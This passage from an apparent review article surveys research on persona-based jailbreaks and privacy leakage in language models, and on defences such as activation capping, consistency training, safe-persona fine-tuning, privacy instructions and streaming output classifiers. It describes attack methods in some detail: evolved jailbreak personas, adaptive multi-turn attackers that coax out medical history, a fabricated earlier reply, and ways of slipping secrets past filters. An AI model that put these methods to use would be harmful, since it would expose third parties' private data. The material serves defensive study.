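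Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors for some traits were usable after only 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning did not weaken the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors; their effect dropped mainly during direct preference optimisation. Post-training seems to weaken characters that the network already has without erasing them, as the changed-speaker explanation requires.

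That leaves open whether role-play attacks use these characters. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to be evil. Successful attacks that matched the persona strongly activated the "evil" direction, while failed direct requests left it near its usual level. This correlation doesn't show that the activation made the attacks succeed, and it may not apply to ordinary assistants, which have had no such training.

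The broadest evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which recorded Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answering the same questions normally and in 275 roles. Each model's Assistant Axis is its average activation when answering normally minus its average activation across the roles. Position along the axis measures how close a model is to its default character. Consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant end, while ghosts and bards are far from it. Adding the axis to pretrained models with no assistant training made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, so the Assistant apparently developed from human characters in the pretraining text.

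Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to comply with it. Adding the persona raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%. Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so counting only refusals would miss much of the improvement.

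Models also moved away from the Assistant when nobody asked them to play a role. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks but drifted during therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. How close they stayed depended mostly on the user's latest message. Competing objectives would not obviously predict this drift, because drift is not harmful in itself and there was no instruction to stay in character that could compete with safety.

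The researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant mattered by giving Qwen a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful question. The further Qwen was from the Assistant in its first answer, the more often it answered the second question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably depends on the character, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

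Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, called activation capping:

h → h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to an activation with a value of 2, raising it to 5, and leaves one with a value of 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping activations this way in several layers cut harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. With a cut that size, an attack that had succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed about 32% of the time. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests, so the benefit on new tests could be smaller.

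### Which explanation fits best

For harmful requests, the best-supported explanation is that a persona changes who the model speaks as. This accounts for the difference between the angel and the demon, the persona vectors that survive post-training, and the benefit of steering back towards the Assistant. But it isn't sufficient, because in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, suppressing the persona did little until they also strengthened refusal, which suggests that the persona and refusal compete. Competing objectives also explain why Wei and colleagues could weaken refusals without a character. Tanwar and Atanasova's finding that the two objectives make conflicting use of the same reward-model neurons fits this explanation, though it did not involve personas.

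The two explanations are hard to separate because an instruction to play a character both changes the speaker and gives the model an instruction to follow. Studies of model internals give the least support to mismatched generalisation, at least to the version in which the network fails to detect the harm. The Claude v1.3 case still suggests that the coverage of refusal training matters.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests, and privacy may work differently. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a model's internal activity can switch off its privacy refusals, and that some of the resulting disclosures are true. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) found directions in models' internal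 activity that make them print more memorised personal data, and removing these directions reduced leakage. Neither study tested a persona, and neither did Goel and colleagues when they found that fine-tuning had reversed a privacy direction.

The finding that the network still recognises the harm is the least likely to carry over to privacy. Chowdhury and colleagues could remove the harm from a request by rewriting it, but the wording of a request for Calder's address may not show whether it is harmful. The network may therefore have no harm signal at all, and mismatched generalisation could then matter more than it does for a request to build a weapon. A change of speaker also explains some leaks of in-context data poorly, because Zhang's open models used hidden facts almost as often when writing as the story's author as when speaking as the character.

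Comparing a pirate with a school secretary would help to separate three explanations for why a role leads a model to disclose private information. Lu and colleagues found that a pirate was among the roles least like Qwen's default character, while a secretary is probably much closer to it. If distance from the default character causes leaks, the pirate should disclose more staff addresses. If the model predicts what its character would do, the secretary should disclose more, because handling addresses is part of the job. If the instruction to stay in character is alone responsible, both roles should leak at similar rates when the instructions are equally firm.

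## Trials of training methods that keep refusals stable across personas

Steering and capping change a network's activity every time it answers. A developer can instead train the model to refuse a harmful request in character whenever it would refuse it out of character. The trials of this training used many kinds of harmful requests, so any benefit for someone like Ruth Calder can only be inferred from them.

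### One safety decision for every persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, state the aim as a hypothesis about an ideal model. For every persona p and every harmful request q,

P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q)

where the vertical bar means "given". A persona may still change the model's tone and the way it organises an answer, but it should not change the chance that the answer is safe.

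To measure how far a model is from this ideal, they use the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities, A and B, which is zero only when the two match:

KL(A ‖ B) = sum over answers of A(answer) × log(A(answer) ÷ B(answer))

The persona's influence on the answer, measured as mutual information, cannot exceed the average divergence between the model's in-character answers and any reference distribution that ignores the persona. The model's answers to the same request without a persona are a convenient reference, because most assistants already refuse harmful requests when not playing a role.

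### Pulling the character towards the plain answer

The researchers first needed personas that defeat refusals. They started with 35 character descriptions and had a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrite and combine them over 40 generations, favouring those that got the largest number of harmful requests answered. They kept 100 varied personas, each of which had succeeded at least 60% of the time.

They then trained the model with a combined loss:

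loss = L_DPO + α × L_SFT + λ × L_PIC

The first term is direct preference optimisation. It used 10,000 pairs of answers to harmful requests made through a persona, and another 10,000 pairs for requests without one. In each pair, the safe answer was the preferred one. If g(answer) is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen earlier copy, then

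L_DPO = −log σ(β × (g(safe) − g(unsafe)))

with β = 0.1. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 harmless requests. The researchers had a third of these answered in character, so that the model would not learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

The third term is the new one:

L_PIC = KL(plain answer ‖ answer in character)

The training algorithm uses the plain answer as a fixed teacher and changes only the answer in character. Otherwise, the two answers could move toward each other, which would weaken the plain refusal. The researchers set α to 0.1 and λ to 1.

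The order of the two answers in the KL term affects how heavily it penalizes rare leaks. Suppose a model can only refuse or disclose, and it discloses in 1 of 10,000 plain answers but 1 of 20 answers in character. The divergence is about 0.05 with the plain answer first, as in L_PIC. It is about 0.26 with the answer in character first, because that order gives much more weight to things the character does and the plain assistant almost never does. The mathematical limit on the persona's influence uses the second order, but Li and colleagues trained with the first so that the character would learn the whole range of safe answers instead of settling on one. For privacy, that choice could leave more occasional leaks.

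### Results on unfamiliar personas

For the main test, Li and colleagues used personas that were not in the training data. These were descriptions of personality types that a different search method had refined with Qwen3-Max. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of direct requests and 77.3% of requests made through these personas. After the full training, the rate with personas fell to 2.6%.

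The table gives averages over seven sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
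| Full method without the consistency term | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

The full method had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. Without its consistency term, it kept about 92% of the improvement on each, so most of the benefit came from combining preference pairs with ordinary examples. In Llama, two-thirds of the term's added benefit came from a single set of jailbreak prompts. Excluding that set, the average attack success rate was 4.7% without the term and 3.9% with it.

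The consistency term also slightly reduced over-refusal, so it is more useful than the attack figures alone indicate. But the full method still made both models refuse more harmless requests than before. Llama refused 17.9% of them, which is more than it refused after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper nevertheless describes the method as avoiding the aggressive refusals that fine-tuning causes.

Role-play quality barely changed. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, the average score for staying in character went from 2.83 to 2.82 in Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 in Llama. This is reassuring because the KL term pulls the whole answer, including its tone, towards the plain one, which could have weakened the persona. However, the term applies only to harmful requests, so a model playing a pirate could keep the character's voice in ordinary conversation but refuse in a generic, scripted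 tone, which the benchmark would probably not detect.

Li and colleagues conclude that their findings support the hypothesis, but the hypothesis describes how an ideal model *should* behave, which an attack success rate can't confirm. The results do show that training can bring two small models close to that ideal on harmful requests. The same automatic judge, WildGuard, selected many of the harmful training requests and scored the final tests, so a kind of harm it misses could go unnoticed at both stages. Computing needs were modest, at about five hours for the persona search and three for the training, on four consumer graphics cards.

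### Learning from the model's own answers

The teacher in this method comes from an older idea called consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models on pairs of prompts, one plain and one with added text such as a role-play. In one version, the model learned to answer the longer prompt as it had answered the plain one. In another, it learned to reproduce the internal activity that the plain prompt had caused. Both reduced the effect of the added text, but training on the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

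A developer who uses this method doesn't have to write example refusals, and if the company changes its policy, the model's new answers to plain prompts become the training data. But Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't teach the model good behaviour it doesn't already show.

That drawback is serious for in-context data. In the TRAP experiments, GPT-5 gave out the private value in response to about 87% of plain questions about a document. Making such a model perfectly consistent across personas would eliminate the persona effect, but the model would still give out the value about 87% of the time, including in character.

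Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed which answers the model learns from. Their model writes its own answer to the role-play version of a request. A frozen copy then reads the same answer as though it were a reply to the plain request, and rates how probable each token would have been. For each token, the penalty is

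log P(token | role-play request) − log P(token | plain request)

If the model starts to comply in character, it uses words that the copy would almost never use after the plain request, so the penalty is large. The average penalty is the KL divergence with the in-character distribution as the first argument, which penalizes rare lapses more heavily than the reverse order would.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate attacker against each defended model, rewarding the attacker whenever it got a harmful answer. This is a harder test than the fixed personas that Li and colleagues used, and the defence still succeeded close to 99% of the time. Training on prewritten answers lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, but the new method largely avoided this kind of damage.

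One of Han and colleagues' examples shows a possible drawback of the new method. The plain request is for a phishing script that would trick people into giving away personal information. The disguised version is for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. A model trained on fixed answers wrote the scene, and the model trained with the new method refused. Han and colleagues count the refusal as correct, and it may be, if the scene would work as a real phishing script. But screenwriters do write scenes about fraud, and a model trained to ignore the fictional setting can't take their purpose into account.

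*Blind Compliance* (2026) is much more pessimistic, and describes the extensive work on resisting persona attacks as having had minimal success. The figures above look better than that. The paper's stronger point is that researchers usually score single responses and so overlook the pressure a user can build up over a long relationship with a character. Li and colleagues tested each persona and request in a single prompt, so their results may not hold for the tenth turn of a story about a school office.

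### Should a role affect what an assistant discloses?

The hypothesis applies only to harmful requests, so someone has to decide whether a request is harmful before considering the role. This is usually possible for instructions to build a weapon, but it is much harder for a request for Calder's address, because under contextual integrity the right answer depends on the recipient. Full invariance would be a mistake for privacy, since a model that ignored every role would give the head teacher and a stalker the same answer.

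A defender of invariance can reply that this objection confuses the user's role with the model's. The identity of the recipient matters, provided that somebody has verified it, but the character in which the assistant speaks does not. In symbols, the requirement would be

P(disclose | persona, context, request) ≈ P(disclose | context, request)

where the context includes the verified recipient and the terms of the disclosure. Three hypothetical cases test this reply.

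| Case | What the role changes | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse, logged in to a hospital's system, asks about the allergies of a patient on her ward | The recipient, whom the hospital has verified | Disclose |
| A user asks the assistant to play a doctor and tell a "colleague" a real patient's diagnosis | Only the character | Withhold |
| A user who claims to be a payroll officer asks for an employee's bank details | Possibly the recipient, but nobody has checked | Withhold until someone checks |

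The nurse's role should change the answer, because a visitor to the ward who asked the same question should be refused. But the context has to include her purpose as well as her identity, because she could use the same genuine login to ask about a neighbour in another hospital whose care she has no part in.

The fictional doctor is the easiest persona to defend against, because the role-play doesn't change who reads the answer. The assistant can stay in character and invent a patient.

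The payroll officer is harder, since the claim might be true and is at least some evidence. How much it is worth depends on how easily other people could make it. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask for bank details are payroll officers, that all of them say so, and that half of the others would say the same. The chance that a person making the claim is a payroll officer is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%

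If the company's login system would wrongly accept only 1 in 1,000 people who aren't payroll officers, a user who logs in successfully has about a 98% chance of being one. A model that treated a typed claim and a successful login alike would ignore nearly all the useful evidence. Moon and colleagues were right to worry about typed claims in TRAP, but giving everyone the same answer makes sense only when the claim is unchecked.

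The reply holds in these cases, but it needs two amendments. The first concerns personas set by the organization that deploys the assistant. Deploying an assistant on a hospital ward or in a school's front office actually changes who sends and receives the information. Li and colleagues put their personas in the same prompt as the question. They did not test whether a model trained this way would also start to ignore a legitimate role set by the hospital.

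The second amendment is that a role can bring stricter duties. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a customer-support persona that must not share customers' personal data, or change an account without verifying the customer's identity. A general assistant with the same record in front of it might have no such rule. Training that made the persona irrelevant in both directions could remove this extra caution. A one-sided requirement would fit better:

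L(persona, context) ≤ L(no persona, context)

A character may disclose less than the plain assistant would in the same context, but not more. A developer could train for this by applying the penalty only when the character is more likely to disclose than the assistant, and by including training pairs in which a different verified recipient should get a different answer. None of these groups tried this.

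Some researchers reject keeping refusals the same across personas for other reasons. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) proposes adjusting the balance between safety and faithful role-play according to the risk of each combination of character and request. *RoleCDE* (2026) finds that models facing a dilemma usually make the conventionally moral choice even when it conflicts with their character's values, and treats this as a fault to correct with fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a novelist who wants a convincing villain, since a villain can betray an invented friend's secret without exposing anyone. But a model trained to act on its character's values might also share a real person's secret if the character is a gossip. Neither approach needs to apply to real people's information.

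### Training in a protective character

A developer could give the model a safer persona instead of making personas irrelevant. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) call this safe-role internalization in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They had Qwen3-Max invent a kind, honest and approachable person and then answer, as that person, 609 questions from personality tests and a survey of values. They added 240 refusals of harmful requests to these answers.

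They chose personality questions because the answers say a lot about the speaker. By Bayes' rule,

P(role | question, answer) = P(answer | question, role) × P(role) ÷ P(answer | question)

Suppose there are only two possible characters, a discreet colleague and a gossip, and both are equally likely. If 90% of discreet colleagues and 10% of gossips would say they never repeat a confidence, that answer raises the probability of the discreet colleague from 50% to 90%. Both would say that the capital of France is Paris, so answering that factual question leaves the probability at 50%.

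Qwen3-Max then rewrote the questionnaire items as everyday situations. For example, a statement about making friends easily became a question about attending a community event in a new neighbourhood. The researchers fine-tuned six small models on the results without describing the character in the prompts, so the models had to learn it from the answers. They trained the comparison models on ordinary conversations and the same harmful requests, paired with standard refusals.

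| Model | Attack success: before | Attack success: standard refusals | Attack success: safe role | Harmless prompts fully answered: standard refusals | Harmless prompts fully answered: safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
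| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

The safe role worked best in Gemma and Llama, which had no earlier instruction tuning. In the two instruction-tuned models at the bottom of the table, it protected less well than standard refusals. Harmful requests wrapped in "Do Anything Now" prompts, which typically give the model an unrestricted persona, succeeded 7.2% of the time against the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 1.3% after training on standard refusals, and 7.2% after training in the safe role. Most companies would start with an assistant that already has a character, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the training then has to change existing behaviour instead of starting afresh.

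The safe role reduced over-refusal compared with standard refusals in five of the six models. Over-refusal remained high, however, and even the best model fully answered only two-thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts. Much of the gain in helpfulness came from adding the everyday situations, which in Gemma raised full compliance from 9.6% to 42.0% and attack success from 0.7% to 1.8%.

Training LRC-4B to take on a safe character protected it much better than describing that character in the system prompt. The prompt lowered attack success only from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after training. Training took under four and a half minutes on one professional graphics card, not counting the time Qwen3-Max took to write and check the data.

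It is unclear whether this character would protect Calder. The instructions for creating it specify integrity, politeness and an approachable manner, but not discretion. An honest and obliging person might well tell a polite caller where a colleague lives. A developer could write a character who keeps confidences and train it with questions about secrets and introductions, but would still have to teach the model who is entitled to the information.

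### Safety rules that develop through attacks

Companies that use a model through an API often can't change its weights. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for them that changes only the text the model receives. The method builds up a store of safety rules for all characters, rules for how a particular character should refuse, and examples of good answers.

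An attacking model writes harmful requests tailored to the character's history and personality, and the defended model answers them. A judge scores each answer for safety (S) and for consistency with the character (C), and the aim is to maximise

J = S × C

This has the same form as OpenAI's safe-completion reward. When an answer fails, another model turns the failure into a new or revised rule and rewrites the answer until it passes. When an attack fails, the attacker revises its methods. For each later request, the system adds the most relevant rules and examples to the prompt.

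| Model | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6 → 35.4 | 96.1% → 97.4% | 62.5% → 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 → 35.6 | 97.2% → 97.8% | 79.6% → 84.0% |

Role-play and safety improved together, so better role-play need not weaken refusals. The two gains had somewhat different causes. Without the stored examples, Kimi-K2's role-play score was only 26.5, and without the attacker, it refused 66.1% of disguised requests. The rules also transferred between models, as Kimi-K2 refused 70.2% of disguised requests when it used the rules developed for GPT-5.2.

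Liao and colleagues also report a 33-point lead on disguised requests over SaRFT, the fine-tuning method of Zhao and colleagues. Much of this lead comes from the difference between the models tested. Liao and colleagues used Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, while the best SaRFT model in the comparison has 9 billion. Kimi-K2 was already 17 points ahead without any defence.

The disguised requests in the table used ciphers and computer code, so they provide little evidence about personas. The experiment was also supposed to include a persona-based attack, but the paper gives no result for it. The contest between the system's own attacker and defender is a better guide. After 1,000 rounds, the attacker's tailored requests reduced the undefended model's refusal rate to 62%. With the rules from 1,000 rounds of defence, the rate was 76%, so the model still did not refuse about a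 quarter of the requests.

A refusal in character isn't always harmless either. In one example, a user asks a model playing Freddy Krueger for an undetectable poison. The model mocks the request, withholds the recipe and tells the user to use claws instead. The researchers present this as a safe answer. By the same measure, a school secretary who refused to give Calder's address but named the street she lives on would also count as safe.

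The paper does not report over-refusal or running costs. A company avoids the expense of retraining but pays a little more for each request, because every answer requires a search for relevant rules and a longer prompt. One privacy advantage of written rules is that they can differ between roles. A hospital's rules could let the ward's assistant discuss allergies with the nurses caring for a patient, while a games company's rules could stop its pirate persona from discussing any real person's health. The rules would still depend on the login system to establish who is asking.

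## Trials of instructions, filters and withheld data

A school that rents a model from a large company usually can't retrain it. It can still give the model written instructions about what to keep private, check each answer before the user reads it, or keep private details out of the model's input. The school's instructions add to the rules that the model's developer has already written.

### What a persona may change under the developers' rules

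OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The October 2025 version defines five levels (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What a persona can change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | Nothing |
| Developer | The business using the model, plus some defaults in the Spec | A company's persona can explicitly replace the defaults, but a user's can't |
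| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Either kind can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Either kind can replace them just by implication |

OpenAI gives the rule against swearing as an example of a guideline, and a user can lift it by asking for a realistic pirate. But if a rule from the school or from the top two levels covers staff addresses, asking the assistant to play a school secretary shouldn't change the answer.

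By default, tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. The strongest attack on ChatGPT in 2023 included a made-up earlier reply in which ChatGPT accepted an unrestricted persona. Under these rules, a model should give such a reply no weight.

OpenAI also commits to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", which fits a user better than Ruth Calder, who doesn't interact with the assistant. OpenAI promises that customisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages businesses that build products on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so the promise might not cover a school's own assistant.

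Some newer rules deal with role-play directly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a Root-level section added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Under a December 2025 update, models should refuse violent, sexualised or self-harm role-play with teenagers. These rules protect the person in the role-play but do little for anyone the characters talk about.

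The latest revision of the Spec, from October 2026, updates its account of which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the five levels are probably still a fair guide. Newsroom America reports a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, and a new default on following social norms. That default comes closest to contextual privacy, but if "default" means what it did in 2025, a business or user may be able to override it. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases.

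Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement than on ranked levels. Businesses may give Claude another name and personality, but they may not use a persona to make it abandon its principles. Claude should refuse to help with illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and privacy violations, whatever a business instructs. For third parties such as Calder, Claude has to weigh privacy alongside other values, such as access to information. The firmest privacy rule therefore protects users but not third parties, who may not know that the conversation is taking place.

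Under both documents, a model playing a secretary would still have to withhold a stranger's address. But OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully follow it, so only testing can show how a model behaves.

### Four privacy instructions and an automatic search for a better one

TRAP, in which most models gave out a document's private values when asked, also tested whether written instructions would stop them. Moon and colleagues compared a basic system prompt that didn't mention privacy with four others. One told the model to maintain the highest level of discretion and security. Another told it not to reveal private data irrelevant to its task, and a third told it not to share private preferences. The fourth, which the researchers wrote for TRAP, let the model use private information for its task but told it never to share that information when asked.

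Stronger instructions raised privacy scores but lowered task accuracy. No instruction gave any model high scores on both. The fourth instruction worked best for the proprietary models, while the basic prompt worked best overall for the open models.

The trade-off probably arises because a model told to guard a passport number may also decline to enter it in a booking tool. The fourth instruction addresses this problem, which may be why it worked best in some cases. The other three fit the test poorly. A passport number isn't a preference, and the task required every value the researchers asked for, so a ban on revealing *irrelevant* data didn't clearly apply. None of the four instructions specified who was entitled to the information.

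Moon and colleagues then had a program search for a better instruction, using a method called TextGrad. The model under test attempted a task and answered a privacy question about the same document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned its mistakes into written criticism and revised the system prompt. The program tested each revision on 18 held-out cases and kept it only if this score held up:

score = 0.5 × task accuracy + 0.5 × privacy score

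The search mostly produced instructions with the same trade-off. Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better than with the handwritten instructions, but its privacy score stayed below 50%.

The scoring rule may have contributed to this. A prompt with 80% task accuracy and 10% privacy scores 45, the same as one with 45% on each, so the rule did not favor the balanced prompt. With only 18 cases, a single changed answer moves task accuracy or privacy by almost 6 points. The researchers also banned softening conditions such as "unless explicitly required". This kept the instructions firm but discouraged rules a school would need, such as letting the assistant give a staff address only to a verified head teacher.

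### A protective identity under pressure

A system prompt can also give the model a persona whose job is to protect privacy. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) tested one called "Agent Safety". The instructions described an agent with a strong security mindset, listed the information it must not reveal, and told it to put secrecy ahead of helpfulness. If a user asked it to change identity, it had to reply with a fixed refusal.

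In one scenario, the agent worked for a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. It was allowed to discuss the patient's latest visit and current conditions but not their family's medical history. In the other, it arranged a job interview and was allowed to reveal only the free slots in a candidate's calendar. The researchers used 20 invented people in each scenario.

A second model played the insurer or interviewer and tried to get the forbidden information. Das and colleagues compared four attackers. The single-turn attacker made up to 100 separate attempts at each person's record, with no memory of the earlier ones. The other three held conversations of up to 100 turns. One used an existing method, one planned several steps ahead, and one chose a new tactic after each reply. The table shows the share of people whose secret the agent revealed.

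| Secret | Single-turn | Existing multi-turn | Planning | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% | 45% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

The identity seemed to protect data reliably against repeated single questions, especially in the scheduling scenario, but it failed to protect many people when the attacker could adapt. In one conversation, the agent first replied that the patient's record showed no family history of coronary disease. The attacker then said that under new guidelines insurers sometimes need hereditary markers, and the agent disclosed a fatal heart attack on the mother's side.

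With 20 people per test, the 10-point gap between the planning and reactive attackers is only two people. The size of the attacker's model made a larger difference. The planning attacker obtained the family history of 55% of patients when it ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, 65% with 32 billion and 90% with 70 billion. The agent under attack always ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, so a newer model might disclose less.

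The experiment doesn't show how much the identity helped, because Das and colleagues used the same safety instructions throughout. They had also chosen those instructions for doing well against single-turn attacks, so the contrast between the first column and the rest is somewhat larger than it would be with randomly chosen instructions.

Agents sometimes leaked a secret without stating it. One agent that was not supposed to reveal a patient's mental health mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred that the patient had depression. The planning attacker learned the mental health condition of 70% of patients, counting both outright disclosures and confident, correct inferences.

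Limiting the length of conversations might help more than improving the wording of instructions. With an honest insurer or interviewer, the agent usually finished in two to five turns, whereas most successful attacks took ten to twenty because the attackers put off the end of the task. A hospital could hand any claim still open after eight turns to staff, but this would not stop an attacker who succeeded before then.

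### Checking the answer as the model writes it

A company can also check what the model writes. The simplest way is to have a second program approve the finished answer, but this makes the user wait. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) check the answer while the model is still writing.

Their method, Self-Sanitize, attaches a small classifier to one of the model's later layers. After each token, the classifier reads the internal activity and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. The system interrupts the model if

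average probability over the last k tokens > τ

where τ is an adjustable threshold. Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a harmless answer, but it also delays detection, so the system holds back the latest few tokens before showing them to the user. When it detects a leak, it discards the held-back tokens and adds an instruction to the conversation telling the model to repair the answer. The model then continues from the last words the user saw.

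Fu and colleagues tested this on four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The first test measured how closely answers to malicious questions matched private examples in the prompt. The second measured how often a model correctly guessed personal attributes, such as age or location, from someone's comments. The third measured how often it repeated private details from an earlier conversation. Lower scores are better in these three columns, but higher scores are better for conversation quality.

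| Defence | Match with private examples (0–100) | Attributes guessed | Earlier details repeated | Conversation quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 45.0% | 28.8% | 7.05 |
| Safety instruction | 49.2 | 46.0% | 12.8% | 6.47 |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 49.5 | 44.7% | 11.1% | 6.81 |
| Parallel review by a second model | 10.4 | 7.5% | 2.1% | 5.17 |
| Self-Sanitize | 7.9 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 7.04 |

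Instructions helped only in the third test, where the request for private details was obvious, and even there the effect depended on the model. The safety instruction lowered LLaMA-2's rate from 11.2% to zero but LLaMA-3.1's only from 49.2% to 48.3%. Neither instruction helped against attribute guessing, where a request can sound innocent.

Self-Sanitize had the lowest average in all three tests and barely affected the quality of ordinary conversation. It added 8% or less to running costs and delays. The parallel review protected privacy nearly as well but reduced conversation quality much more.

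The classifier was right about 97% of the time, but it could still raise many false alarms if breaches are rare. If 1 in 1,000 answers contained a breach and the classifier were wrong 3% of the time on both kinds of answer, it would raise about 31 false alarms for every breach it caught. The conversation scores suggest that interrupting and repairing a harmless answer may do little damage, but a school that asked staff to review every alarm would have them spend most of their reviewing time on harmless answers.

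For most of the models, the classifier detected a leak within 10 tokens, but an email address can be shorter than that. The system therefore has to hold back enough text to cover the delay. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a business that uses a closed model through an API can't install it.

Fu and colleagues did not test personas separately. A classifier that uses the model's internal activity might detect a leak even when the model has adopted a pirate persona, but it still can't identify who will read the answer.

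Moon and colleagues list four ways information can get past a filter that checks the text of an answer. The model may paraphrase the secret, encode it, spread it over several turns, or give facts that let somebody infer it. The sertraline case is an example of the last. A filter that searched for "depression" would have missed the disclosure.

### TRAP's impossibility theorem

After the four instructions and the automatic search all failed, Moon and colleagues concluded that the problem was fundamental. They argue that no "soft" defence, meaning one that changes the probability of a leak without ruling it out, can guarantee both a completed task and zero risk of leakage. They count both instructions and training as soft defences.

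Suppose a model's input contains a private text s, followed by an attack N tokens long. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. At every position, whatever came before, the chance of an event that triggers a leak is greater than some fixed number ε, which is above zero.
2. If the model can complete the task, at least one such trigger exists, because the model has had to process the private information.

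The conclusion is

P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^N

At each position, the chance of no trigger is at most 1 − ε, so the chance of no trigger across all N positions is at most (1 − ε)^N. The chance of at least one trigger is therefore at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The same formula gives the chance of at least one leak in repeated attempts, with attempts in place of positions.

To justify the first assumption, Moon and colleagues point to softmax, the final step in which a language model turns its scores into probabilities. For a token with score z,

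P(token) = e^z ÷ (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Since e^z is always positive, every token has some chance of coming next. Training can lower that chance but can't make it exactly zero.

How much this matters depends on ε. For an attack of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, if ε is 0.001, but only about 0.1% if ε is 0.000001. The theorem gives no estimate of ε for any real model, so it can't show whether a well-trained assistant is closer to the first case or the second.

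### Does the theorem hold up?

The first assumption requires a single minimum above zero that the chance of a trigger meets at every position. Softmax guarantees only that each chance is above zero. If the chance is 0.1% at the first position and halves at each one after that, every chance is positive, yet the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however long the attack continues.

Any real network's scores have limits, so the minimum probability in the theorem presumably exists, but it may be far too small to matter. If a phone number takes ten tokens and each has at least a one-in-a-million chance, the guaranteed minimum for the full phone number is 1 in 10^60.

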